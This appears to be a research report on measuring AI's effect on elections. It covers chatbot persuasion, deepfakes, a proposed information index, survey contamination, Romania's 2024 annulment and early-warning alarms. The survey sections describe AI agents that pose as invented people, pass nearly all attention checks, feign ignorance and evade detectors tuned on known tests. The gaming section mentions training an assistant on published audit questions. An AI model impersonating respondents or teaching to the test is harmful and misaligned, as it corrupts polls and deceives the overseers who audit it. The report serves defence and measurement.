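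Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates rather than issues in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points.

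The models mostly used facts and evidence rather than psychological tricks. In all three countries, the ones arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the models persuade because they offer factual claims and explain things clearly.

Lin and colleagues found larger effects than studies of television advertising usually report. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, reaches a more cautious conclusion. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as actual campaign ads. Including the cost of finding voters and getting them to talk to a chatbot, the researchers estimated that persuading one person would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning.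 But campaigns could reach far more people by ordinary methods, because people see television ads without choosing to.

Researchers told the models in these experiments to persuade. An ordinary assistant asked about two candidates usually summarises both, so its effect on voters is probably smaller. It can still favour one side through its choice of facts or sources, and campaigns may build their own chatbots. Models have also improved since these experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results on model size suggest that newer ones could be more persuasive.

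### Deepfakes, votes and trust

The evidence that fake videos change votes is weaker than the evidence that conversations with AI assistants do, though people often worry more about the videos. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, tested whether invented political scandals fooled Americans. Deepfake videos convinced nearly half of the participants, but text and audio versions of the same scandals were about as convincing. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that people who want to deceive voters can do so without AI.

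*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), by Vaccari and Chadwick, reports an experiment in which 2,005 people in the UK watched versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. Viewers were more likely to end up unsure whether it was real than to believe it, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Some of that distrust may be sensible, since social media does contain fakes, but distrust becomes harmful when people also stop believing accurate reports.

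Politicians can exploit doubt about what is real by calling a true story fake. Researchers call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested for it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians when it was reported in text, but not when it was shown on video. Viewers could trust video more reliably at the time, so dismissing a real video may work better as realistic fakes become common.

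The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* also argues that deepfakes are gradually eroding trust. That is plausible, although trust in elections also falls for reasons unrelated to AI. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey from July and August, only 20% of adults thought it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. Repeating that question every year would show whether people's confidence was changing, but not whether their doubts were justified.

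Counting the votes that fakes change would miss most of the harm from distrust. Researchers could measure it by showing a random sample of voters a mixture of real and fake clips and recording how often they believe the fakes and reject the real ones. If voters rejected more real clips each year, distrust would be doing damage even if no fake had changed a vote.

### From an experiment to an election

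A 3.9-point effect in an experiment does not mean a 3.9-point change in an election result. Researchers choose the participants, pay them to finish the conversation and measure their opinions soon afterwards. In an election, most voters never have such a conversation, some of the effect fades, and other voters get arguments for the opposing candidate.

Voters who consult AI assistants may also be harder to persuade, because committed supporters may consult them more often than undecided voters do. In one poll, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 9% of voters who were undecided in the congressional race were likely to consult a chatbot about it, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters.

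A rough formula puts these factors together:

change in vote share = reach × net direction × effect × share that lasts

Reach is the share of voters who have a conversation that could influence their choice. Net direction is the difference between the shares of those conversations that favour each side. If 60% favour one candidate and 40% the other, the net direction is 20%. The formula also treats each point on the preference scale as a point of vote share among the people reached. This tends to overstate the effect on votes, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will usually still vote for the opponent.

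| | Arguments mostly cancel out | All favour one side | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Net direction | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Effect (points) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Share that lasts | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Change in vote share (points) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Change in the gap between two candidates (points) | 0.06 | 0.31 | 4 |
| The same gap among 4 million votes | About 2,500 | About 12,500 | 160,000 |

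The 10% reach is the share of adults in the September poll who had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. The effects are the ones Lin and colleagues found among opposing voters in the United States, and in Canada and Poland. The 40% comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured opinions a month after the conversation. The other values are assumptions.

In the first case, AI could decide only an extremely close race. In the extreme case it would decide many, but that requires a fifth of voters to have conversations that all push the same way and have effects that never wear off. Changing only the assumption about direction, from the first column to the second, makes the effect five times as large. A slight bias in an assistant that most people use could therefore matter more than much stronger persuasion by several assistants that favour different sides.

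After the midterms, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) wrote in *Inside AI's election news diet* that an uncontroversial early verdict was that AI "didn't decide many votes". The first column makes that plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. A change of 0.06 points would be far too small for an opinion poll to detect, since the margin of error is usually about three points.

Wrong answers about how to vote work differently, because errors on each side do not make up for one another. Suppose that the 12% of adults who had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote are typical of voters, that each asks one question, and that 5.9% of the answers are seriously misleading. Suppose also that one in ten of the people who get such an answer loses the chance to vote because of it. The share of voters affected is:

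0.12 × 0.059 × 0.10 = 0.07%

Among 4 million voters, that is about 2,800 people. If they were split evenly between the parties, the result would not change, but they would still have lost their vote. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, since some people check the official website and others learn of the mistake in time. Election officials could help replace it with a real figure by asking voters whose ballots they reject, or who arrive too late, where they got their instructions.

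## Combining the measures into one index

Misleading answers from AI assistants could cause about 2,800 of 4 million voters to lose their vote, according to an estimate made by multiplying a survey result by an audit result and a guess. An index of the information stage would also have to combine different kinds of evidence, but its makers would need to use the same rule at every election. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the score changed because voters were worse informed or because the rule had changed.

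### Four kinds of evidence

| Part | What it adds | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Judgments about things nobody can count, such as whether coverage was balanced | Once an election (PEI) or once a year (Digital Society Project) | Few respondents, who may all make the same mistake |
| Sampled content | The share of what people view that is false | Monthly, if fact-checkers can keep up | Leaves out private messages |
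| Audits of AI assistants | The accuracy of answers that only one voter sees | Daily | Auditors have to guess what voters ask |
| Surveys of voters | Whether people know how to vote and believe accurate reports | Weekly online, or once an election face to face | AI-written answers |

Expert surveys are best at capturing features that are hard to observe directly, according to International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026). Observational data depends less on the opinions of the people who collect it, but often has gaps in coverage.

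International IDEA leaves surveys of the general public out of its indices because they cover too few countries and years, respondents know very different amounts about institutions and apply different standards, and some are afraid to answer honestly. Most of these objections concern asking people to rate their institutions. They are weaker for a question with a right answer, such as the date of the election, because respondents don't need a shared standard to answer it and the question is meant to measure differences in knowledge. Fear would still distort answers about trust.

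Voter surveys also differ from the other parts of the index because they measure what voters know, while the other parts measure possible causes of ignorance, such as false posts and wrong answers from assistants. If voters learn the wrong deadline from an assistant, both the audit score and the survey score fall, and an index that adds them counts the same harm twice. If voters see many falsehoods but still know the facts, the index gives a middling score that shows neither the high exposure nor the accurate knowledge.

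### Average, geometric mean or lowest score

Suppose researchers have put all four parts on a scale from 0 to 100. Between two elections, a platform removes many false posts, but an update to a popular AI assistant makes it give outdated voting rules. The scores below are invented.

| | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | 60 | 75 |
| Sampled content | 60 | 80 |
| AI assistants | 70 | 20 |
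| Voters' knowledge and trust | 70 | 75 |
| **Average** | 65 | 62.5 |
| **Geometric mean** | 64.8 | 54.8 |
| **Lowest score** | 60 | 20 |

The average falls by only 2.5 points, even though the score for assistants falls by 50. A change that small would be hard to notice, because with seven experts at each election, chance alone could move the expert rating by more than 20 points, and so the average by more than five.

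The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄)^(1/4)

The geometric mean, G, falls by ten points because a low score pulls down the whole product. An extra point on any part with score *x* raises G by about G/(4x). At the second election, one more point for assistants would add about 0.68, while one more point for sampled content would add 0.17. Either would add 0.25 to the average. Each point that researchers, companies and governments add therefore raises the geometric mean most when it goes to the weakest part.

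The UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, switched from an average to a geometric mean in 2010 for this reason. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, explains that under the old formula a high score on one part could fully make up for a low score on another. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion objected that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones. The same thing would happen in an election index. Once the assistants' score has dropped to 20, a point gained in voters' knowledge adds 0.18 to the index instead of 0.25, although it matters just as much to the voters.

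The geometric mean also fails when any score is 0, because the whole index then becomes 0. PEI includes scores of 0, for example for Syria's electoral laws. The index's makers would have to set a minimum score, and a minimum of 1 would give very different results from a minimum of 10.

Taking the lowest score shows the collapse clearly but ignores the other scores. If sampled content had also dropped from 80 to 30, the lowest score would still have been 20. Noise also biases the lowest score downward. If all four parts have a true score of 65 and a standard error of five points, the lowest will be about 60 on average, because one of them usually comes out too low by chance. If researchers later halved the errors by collecting more data, the index would rise by between two and three points without any change in the campaign.

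The scales of the measures affect the index as much as the weights do, whichever formula the makers choose. Suppose the share of views going to accurate posts ranges from 75% to 85% across countries, while expert scores range from 20 to 80. With equal weights, the expert scores would determine almost the entire ranking.

### One number or several

International IDEA publishes 30 indices for 174 countries, built from 155 indicators, and declines to combine them into a single "mash-up", as it calls it. Its main reason is that countries can achieve democracy in different ways, so separate scores are more informative.

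A dashboard has a cost of its own. Democracy Reporting International's *Digital Democracy Risk Assessment* (2020) put 21 indicators for 27 EU countries and the UK side by side, under the headings of state, politics, media and society. It combined expert ratings with the EU's opinion surveys and kept every indicator on its original scale. If 21 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of showing a significant change by accident, the chance that at least one does so is:

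1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%

When the measures are reported separately in a color-coded table, people can usually find a red cell to support claims of a crisis or a green cell to deny one. A single index with a published formula makes this selective reporting harder.

Colours can also mislead when they show only how countries compare with each other. Democracy Reporting International coloured the best third of countries green and the worst third red on each indicator, although it acknowledged that virtually all of them performed well on some indicators. If a new AI product misinformed voters equally in all 28 countries, no colour would change. An index meant to track AI needs fixed thresholds, because the same products reach many countries at about the same time.

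An information-stage index has only four parts, so a report can print all four scores, each with its margin of error. It could also print their geometric mean for long-term comparisons. Four scores are harder to quote in a headline than one, but the invented example shows that a headline based on the average could be badly misleading.

### Separating AI from other causes

If the index falls sharply between two elections, readers can't tell from the index alone what caused the drop. In the same period, a platform may have cut its moderation staff, a party may have begun to lie more, local newspapers may have closed and AI tools may have spread.

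One way to find out is to compare places where something changed with places where it did not. Imagine that Google removed AI summaries from election searches in country A but kept them in country B, and that researchers tested voters' knowledge before and after:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

If knowledge rises from 60 to 68 in A and from 62 to 65 in B, the estimated effect of removing the summaries is 8 − 3 = 5 points. This estimate is correct only if knowledge would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. If a newspaper chain in B closed that year, part of the 5 points is due to the closure. Researchers can check whether knowledge changed by similar amounts in earlier elections, but that does not rule out a new difference.

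Laws that take effect at different times in different states allow a similar comparison, which Gueorguieva and colleagues used for AI labelling laws. The comparison can mislead when the state used as a baseline already has the law. Suppose a law reduces the share of deceptive AI ads by two points in its first year and another two in its second, and state X adopts it in 2024 and state Y in 2025. From 2024 to 2025 the share drops by two points in both states, so a researcher who compares Y with X will wrongly conclude that Y's law did nothing. The usual model, with an effect for each state and each year, can include comparisons like this one. Comparing each state only with states that have no law yet avoids the problem.

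Even a sound estimate of this kind measures only the law's effect. To learn how AI affected voters, researchers would also have to test voters' knowledge in the same states. If a law removed most deceptive AI ads and voters knew no more than before, the ads were probably not a major cause of their ignorance.

A third approach uses a baseline from before people used generative AI widely, in practice before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. PEI's older media questions go back to 2012, but it first asked about disinformation in 2023, too late for a baseline. Researchers could create a baseline for sampled content by having fact-checkers judge archived posts from elections around 2018 under today's rules. However, platforms have since deleted some of the false posts, so this baseline would understate how much false content there was. No earlier baseline can exist for assistants, and the best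 substitute is a comparison with ordinary search results, like the one NPR made.

The effect of AI is harder to isolate than the effects of the other causes. Newspapers close town by town, and parties differ in how much they lie, but the main AI products reach almost everyone at once, so few places without them remain for comparison. People who use AI also differ from people who don't in age, education and interest in politics, so comparing the two groups would not solve the problem. A randomised experiment would solve it for AI assistants. Researchers could ask half of a group of volunteers to use an assistant for their election questions in the last month of a campaign, ask the other half not to, and then test both halves. The experiment would not measure the effect of living among AI-made posts and ads.

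Until such evidence exists, it would help to report the size of a fall separately from the confidence that AI caused it. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) recommends this separation for analysts who track manipulation campaigns. Weak evidence of serious harm can justify close monitoring but not an accusation.

### What the 2024 retrospectives established

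Meta, PolitiFact, CIVICUS, and Kapoor and Narayanan mostly agreed in their retrospectives on the 2024 elections that AI fakes had mattered less than people feared. International IDEA emphasised in its study of seven countries that information pollution works differently under different kinds of government, so a global conclusion may not hold everywhere.

These findings show that AI fakes did not dominate the falsehoods that journalists and fact-checkers noticed. They can't establish whether AI left people worse informed, because they don't compare voters' knowledge with that of voters in a period or place without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan came closest to a causal test by asking what each item would have cost to make without AI. Their approach shows whether a given fake required AI, but not whether lower costs led people to make more fakes.

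The verdicts are also becoming outdated. US campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in 2026 than in 2024, so 2024 is a poor guide to later elections.

### AI-written answers in surveys

Voter surveys are the only part of the index that measures what people know, and the part that AI can contaminate most directly. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions survey companies use to catch careless respondents and simple bots.

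Westwood then calculated how many such agents it would have taken to reverse which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 people, and between 10 and 52 agents would have been enough. So few were needed because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is 16 people, so adding 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it.

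Contamination would distort a test of knowledge in a less obvious way. Suppose that 70% of real voters know the registration deadline and that AI agents always get it right. If agents make up 5% of the sample, the survey result will be 71.5%. If they make up 20% at the next election, it will be 76%. The score would rise as AI spread, even if voters had learned nothing. The size of the error is hard to predict, because agents can pretend to be ignorant. Westwood's agent identified 95.5% of US state capitals when playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% when playing someone who had not finished high school.

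Researchers disagree about how many AI agents take real surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and ordinary agents often failed, then used them on seven online survey platforms. They counted failing any one of the five as a sign of AI.

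| Respondents | Share failing |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Amazon's MTurk | 41.0% |

The samples had about 75 to 205 people each, so differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. Prolific's rate is not significantly higher than the rate for people tested in person. Some online failures may come from humans who looked up or pasted their answers. But the flagged responses changed the results. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant after Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses.

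Survey specialists have objected to the more alarming claims. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes one survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that keeps up a false identity on a survey panel for months. It argues that Westwood demonstrated only the one-survey agent, while good panels check devices and track members over time. One critic works for Prolific and another has advised it.

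Prolific also funded a study that found far less contamination. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared to come from AI, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots, since the chatbots the researchers tested outperformed humans on nearly all measures. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders check its detector. MTurk was the worst platform in both sets of results, which also suggest that carefully run panels were still usable in 2026.

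Partial use of AI is harder to measure. In a pilot study on Prolific, described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have been copying the question into a chatbot, though copying alone doesn't prove it. In the benchmark *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), detectors could recognise answers that AI had written from scratch, but did little better than guessing when an agent had completed the whole survey. Zhang and colleagues caught their agents largely by the way they typed, which can't be seen in the finished answers.

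Face-to-face interviews with randomly selected people avoid nearly all of this contamination. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes the case for two long-running US surveys of this kind, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey. Such surveys are too slow and expensive to repeat every week, so an index would probably need a frequent online survey and an occasional face-to-face one with the same questions. A growing gap between their results would be a sign of contamination. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) proposes another sign, that answers become more alike, since many agents are near copies of one another.

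Stricter identity checks would also help, but they would reduce privacy. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers and political minorities would be among the first to refuse eye-tracking or biometric checks. Without them, an election survey would overstate how well informed the public was.

### Language models in place of experts

AI models could also replace the experts, and would be cheap enough to use every day. At the prices in Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), *JEV versus LLMs*, a model can rate 171 countries on 53 of V-Dem's questions for about 11 cents.

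Weidmann and colleagues ran the first large test, giving two models V-Dem's questions about 2023 word for word. They compared the answers with scores that V-Dem had released after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The average correlation with V-Dem's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama-3.1 70B. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries lower than V-Dem did, while Llama rated 97% of them higher. The gaps were widest where V-Dem's own experts disagreed most, mainly in poorer and less democratic countries. Averaging the two models removed most of the gap, but this would not have worked if both had rated countries lower than V-Dem did.

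Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test in autumn 2026 with newer models:

| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem |
|---|---|
| JEV, which chooses from fixed answers and doesn't write text | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o (recomputed from the earlier test) | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 70B (recomputed from the earlier test) | 0.50 |

Developers trained the newer models after V-Dem had published the scores, so the models may have memorized some of them. Even with this advantage, they barely improved on GPT-4o. They are inexpensive models, and the strongest ones available might do better. All of the models did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. That is a serious fault in a monitoring tool, because a model that rates a country by its reputation will look accurate until conditions there get worse.

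*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) argues for using models when a sudden shock leaves no time for an ordinary survey. Its example is the 2025 mass layoffs at US federal agencies, which it links to the agencies' perceived ideology and their reputation as knowledge institutions. Those reputations were probably well established before the layoffs, so models could have learned them in training. Models are less likely to have learned how well a campaign informed voters last month.

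Models are more dependable when researchers give them text to classify. GPT-6 Luna agreed with trained annotators on whether a tweet concerned content moderation for 91% of tweets from 2020 and 2021 and 84% of tweets from 2023. The annotators also agreed with each other less often on the later tweets, so those may have been harder to classify. Rare categories are riskier because a model can miss most of the relevant items. When Denney and DiGiuseppe gave Qwen3.8-27B only the names of the categories, it found 6 of the 53 articles about conflict in a set of 322 news stories. Models could therefore help sort millions of sampled posts by topic if people check a random selection of the posts that the models reject as off-topic.

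### When the score starts to matter

If newspapers reported the index and regulators acted on it, the people it measures would have reasons to change the score without helping voters. An AI company could have its assistant refuse election questions, or train it on the questions that auditors had published. A government could make false content disappear by blocking a platform, as Mauritius might have done. Campaigns can use AI to vary the wording of a message, which, as Scala notes, weakens detectors that look for exact copies.

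Zhang and colleagues tested how much an AI agent benefits when its designer knows the detection tests. Six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey failed the tests every time. A seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while human participants took 8.2 minutes and earned $1. That cost deters people who answer surveys for the money, but not someone who wants to change a poll's result. Running the 52 agents that Westwood's hardest poll required would cost about $320, though it would be difficult to get the panel to accept 52 false identities.

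Tchernichovski and Jacoby add that people who run agents learn from each published set of tests which behaviour to suppress. Removing the agents that fail leaves the ones that pass for others to copy.

The index's makers could keep part of each measure secret. At every election, an audit might ask assistants 100 fixed questions to show the trend, and 100 new, secret questions of similar difficulty. If an assistant answered 95% of the fixed questions correctly and 75% of the new ones, the 20-point gap would be a rough measure of how far its developer had adapted it to the test. The team could release each secret set after the election so other researchers could check the work, then write a new set for the next election.

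## Warning before votes are counted

Secret audit questions would make an index harder to game, but an index published after the vote would still give no warning. PEI surveys its experts about a month after the vote and published its scores for 2024 in July 2025. V-Dem publishes its ratings for each year the following March. International IDEA scheduled the review of 2025's elections in its *Annual Reviews of Global Elections* for early September 2026. A warning requires a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the outcome it is used to predict.

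### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent who had been far behind in the polls, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with 22.94% of the vote. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) describes him as ultranationalist and pro-Russian. The dates in the table come mainly from the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) and a decision of the European Court of Human Rights, *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*.

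| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June | Supporters' Telegram channel opens; it later coaches them on promoting Georgescu on TikTok |
| 30 October to 5 November | Polls put Georgescu below 1% |
| 11 November | A network of TikTok accounts that promotes him becomes fully active |
| 15–20 November | Polls put him sixth, with 6.2% |
| 20–21 November | Polls put him at 10.6%; the electoral bureau orders the removal of posts that lack the required campaign code |
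| 22 November | TikTok confirms that it has blocked the posts in Romania |
| 24 November | Georgescu wins the first round |
| 28 November | The national defence council announces that TikTok gave one candidate, whom it does not name, preferential treatment |
| 2 December | After a recount, the Constitutional Court validates the first round |
| 4 December | The president declassifies the intelligence |
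| 6 December | The Constitutional Court annuls the whole election, two days before the second round |

Some warning signs were public before the vote. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), Georgescu's TikTok followers and video views more than tripled in the week of 10–16 November, and comments on his videos quadrupled. He had hardly any advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, where the main parties spent about €4.94 million in the month before the election, so anyone who tracked only the parties' paid advertising there would have missed him.

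TikTok had information that the public did not. On 28 November, it confirmed to the Romanian authorities that one user had paid $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu between 24 October and 24 November. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a TikTok official reportedly told the European Parliament on 3 December that the company had removed 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers before the first round. Voters could have used those figures two weeks earlier, although they do not show how many of the accounts had promoted Georgescu.

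The electoral bureau acted before the vote, but slowly. It made its decision on 20 November, the request went to TikTok the next morning, and TikTok replied nearly 30 hours later. The Romanian Intelligence Service wrote that the posts were still available in Romania on election day. Three days after the vote, Euronews (2024) reported that the authorities were being criticized for missing the surge.

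Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the defence council did not publish its findings of 28 November. The Constitutional Court validated the first round while the findings were still secret, and reversed its decision four days later.

The evidence is disputed. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion article, argues that the declassified papers give no concrete basis for linking Georgescu's campaign to Russia. The intelligence service's note describes coordination in detail, but its claim that the TikTok campaign secured his victory is an inference. TikTok told the authorities that 76 of the 1,183 accounts that used one of his hashtags in all their videos existed only to promote him, and that most of the others belonged to real people who had posted voluntarily.

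The role of AI is even less clear. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons, which include undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. But the intelligence service's note describes recommendation algorithms, paid influencers and coached volunteers, and no AI-generated posts. Much of the material was unlabelled promotion that was not necessarily false. A weekly count of AI-generated posts, or of false ones, might therefore have shown nothing unusual.

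### What the experts recorded afterwards

Seven experts rated the election for PEI. If the project kept to its usual timetable, they answered in late December, after the annulment. Garnett and colleagues published the scores in July 2025, two months after Romania held the repeat election.

| Stage | Romania 2024 | Poland 2023 | Average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign media | 36 | 36 | 48 |
| Campaign finance | 33 | 46 | 43 |
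| Voting process | 80 | 81 | 65 |
| Vote count | 83 | 80 | 69 |
| Results | 53 | 74 | 66 |

The experts gave high marks to the voting and the count, which nobody had shown to be faulty, and low marks to the campaign. A single overall score of 52 would have hidden this difference. The experts knew the court's decision, so the scores of 33 for finance and 36 for media may partly reflect the court's reasoning.

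Media scores would make poor alarms even if they came out in time. Poland had an identical score, and no court annulled its election. Hungary (21), Serbia (23) and Montenegro (29) scored even lower in their latest elections. The score measures how good a campaign was, including faults that had existed for years, whereas an alarm has to detect a sudden change.

### Building an alarm

The first step is to set a baseline, the level that researchers expect when nothing unusual is happening. It should come from the same stage of earlier campaigns, since all kinds of political posts become more common as a vote approaches. Researchers also have to fix exactly what they count, because switching between counts can create a false surge or collapse. EDMO reports that Georgescu's posts had 62.7 million views by the first round, while Alliance4Europe's *Georgescu’s Unexpected Win* gives 98 million for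 his account between September and 18 November, and another 52 million a week later. DFRLab's total is 1.4 billion, probably because it includes other people's videos about him.

The second step is to measure the same thing every week. If fact-checkers judge a random sample of 200 political posts each week, and 10% of posts were false at the same stage of earlier campaigns, sampling error alone gives the weekly share a standard error of about 2.1 points. A simple rule would raise an alarm when one week's share exceeds 16.4%, which is three standard errors above the baseline. It would catch a sudden, large rise but could miss a smaller one that lasts for weeks.

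A running sum catches the smaller rise. Statisticians call it a CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and factories have long used it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. If x(t) is the measure in week *t*, the sum is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − slack)

The slack is a small allowance for ordinary variation, often half the size of the rise that researchers want to detect, so two points for a rise of four. A week adds to the sum only if its share is above 12%, and the sum never drops below zero, so a quiet month does not offset a later rise. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold, here 6. The weekly shares below are invented.

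| Week | False posts, x(t) | x(t) − 10 − 2 | Running sum, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9% | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 13% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15% | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 16% | 4 | 8: alarm |
| 6 | 15% | 3 | 11 |

The single-week rule never triggers an alarm, because no weekly share exceeds 16.4%. The running sum triggers one in week 5. With a threshold of 3, it would have done so a week earlier, but false alarms would be more common. If sampling were the only source of variation, a threshold of 6 would give a false alarm about once a decade, and a threshold of 3 about once a year.

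Checking every week multiplies the chances of a false alarm, just as checking many indicators at once does. With a 5% chance each week and independent weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 26-week campaign is:

1 − 0.95²⁶ = 74%

Running the same test on four separate measures would raise the chance of at least one false alarm over the campaign to more than 99%. To keep that chance at 5% for one measure, researchers would have to reduce the weekly chance of a false alarm to about 0.2%, and would then miss more real problems.

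### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate alarm is usually wrong when the thing it looks for is rare. Nobody knows how many elections someone seriously manipulates through the information stage, but take one in 20 as an example. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, so it catches eight of every ten such elections, and that it also sounds in 10% of the others. Among 200 elections:

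- 10 are seriously manipulated, and the alarm sounds in 8 of them.
- 190 are not, and the alarm sounds in 19 of them.

Of the 27 alarms, 8 are correct, or about 30%. If one election in five were manipulated, about 67% of alarms would be correct, and if one in 100 were, only about 7% would be. Experts who disagree about how common manipulation is will therefore interpret the same alarm differently, even if they accept its error rates.

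A second, independent test helps considerably. If it is as accurate as the first and officials act only when both tests indicate manipulation, they will act correctly in about 6.4 of the 200 elections and wrongly in 1.9, so about 77% of their actions will be correct. But they will miss more than a third of the manipulated elections. The tests must also be independent. A count of false posts and a survey of journalists who have read that count would tend to indicate manipulation together, whether or not any had occurred.

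Whether 30% is good enough depends on what officials do next. If *P* is the probability that the alarm is right, acting on it is worthwhile when:

P × (harm that the action prevents) > (1 − P) × (harm that the action does if the alarm is false)

At 30% confidence, the harm prevented must be at least 2.3 times the harm of acting by mistake. Asking a platform to check a group of accounts easily passes this test, since a mistaken request wastes only some staff time. Annulling an election falls far short of it. Romania's annulment cancelled roughly nine million votes, so the court needed to be nearly certain.

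An alert based on view counts would almost certainly have flagged Georgescu. Spread evenly from the start of September, his account's 98 million views would average about nine million a week, and it then gained 52 million in one week. But that week ended the day after the vote, so some of the views may have come from people who had just learned who he was. The EDMO figures are better evidence because the week they cover ended eight days before polling day.

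The same alarm would also sound for honest candidates who suddenly become popular. During the repeat election, the Romanian civil society group Expert Forum counted TikTok views from January to April 2025. It found 358.7 million for George Simion and 138 million for Nicușor Dan, who won the presidency that May, according to Spotmedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over*. Views were therefore not a reliable guide to the result, and an alarm based on them should lead to an investigation of where they came from, not to a conclusion.

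Expert Forum also found that other candidates had copied Georgescu's methods, and warned that coordinated accounts could become a normal campaign tool. If every campaign uses networks of accounts, a monitor who updates the baseline each year will gradually treat them as ordinary and stop flagging them, even though nothing has improved. Keeping the original baseline alongside the updated one would show this drift.

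### Who raises the alarm during a campaign

A statistical alarm can only point to something unusual. Someone then has to decide whether it matters and whether to tell the public, and several countries and organisations have arrangements for making these decisions.

The best-known public protocol is Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, a cabinet directive from 2019. Security agencies brief five senior civil servants during the campaign. The five announce an incident only if they agree that, alone or together with others, it threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. They consider how badly the incident affects the election, whether it could destroy public confidence in the result, and how sure officials are of their information.

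The five announced nothing in 2019 or 2021. A public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue later found that foreign interference had not changed which party governed after either election, but might have affected the result in a small number of districts. An incident in one district is unlikely to reach a threshold that refers to the whole country. In the 2025 campaign, officials also gave regular public briefings on activity below the threshold, including an influence operation about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, on the Chinese app WeChat.

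Canadian university researchers run a parallel system through the Canadian Digital Media Research Network that grades incidents by severity. This lets them report a small incident as a small one. With a single threshold, they could only say nothing or announce that the election is in danger.

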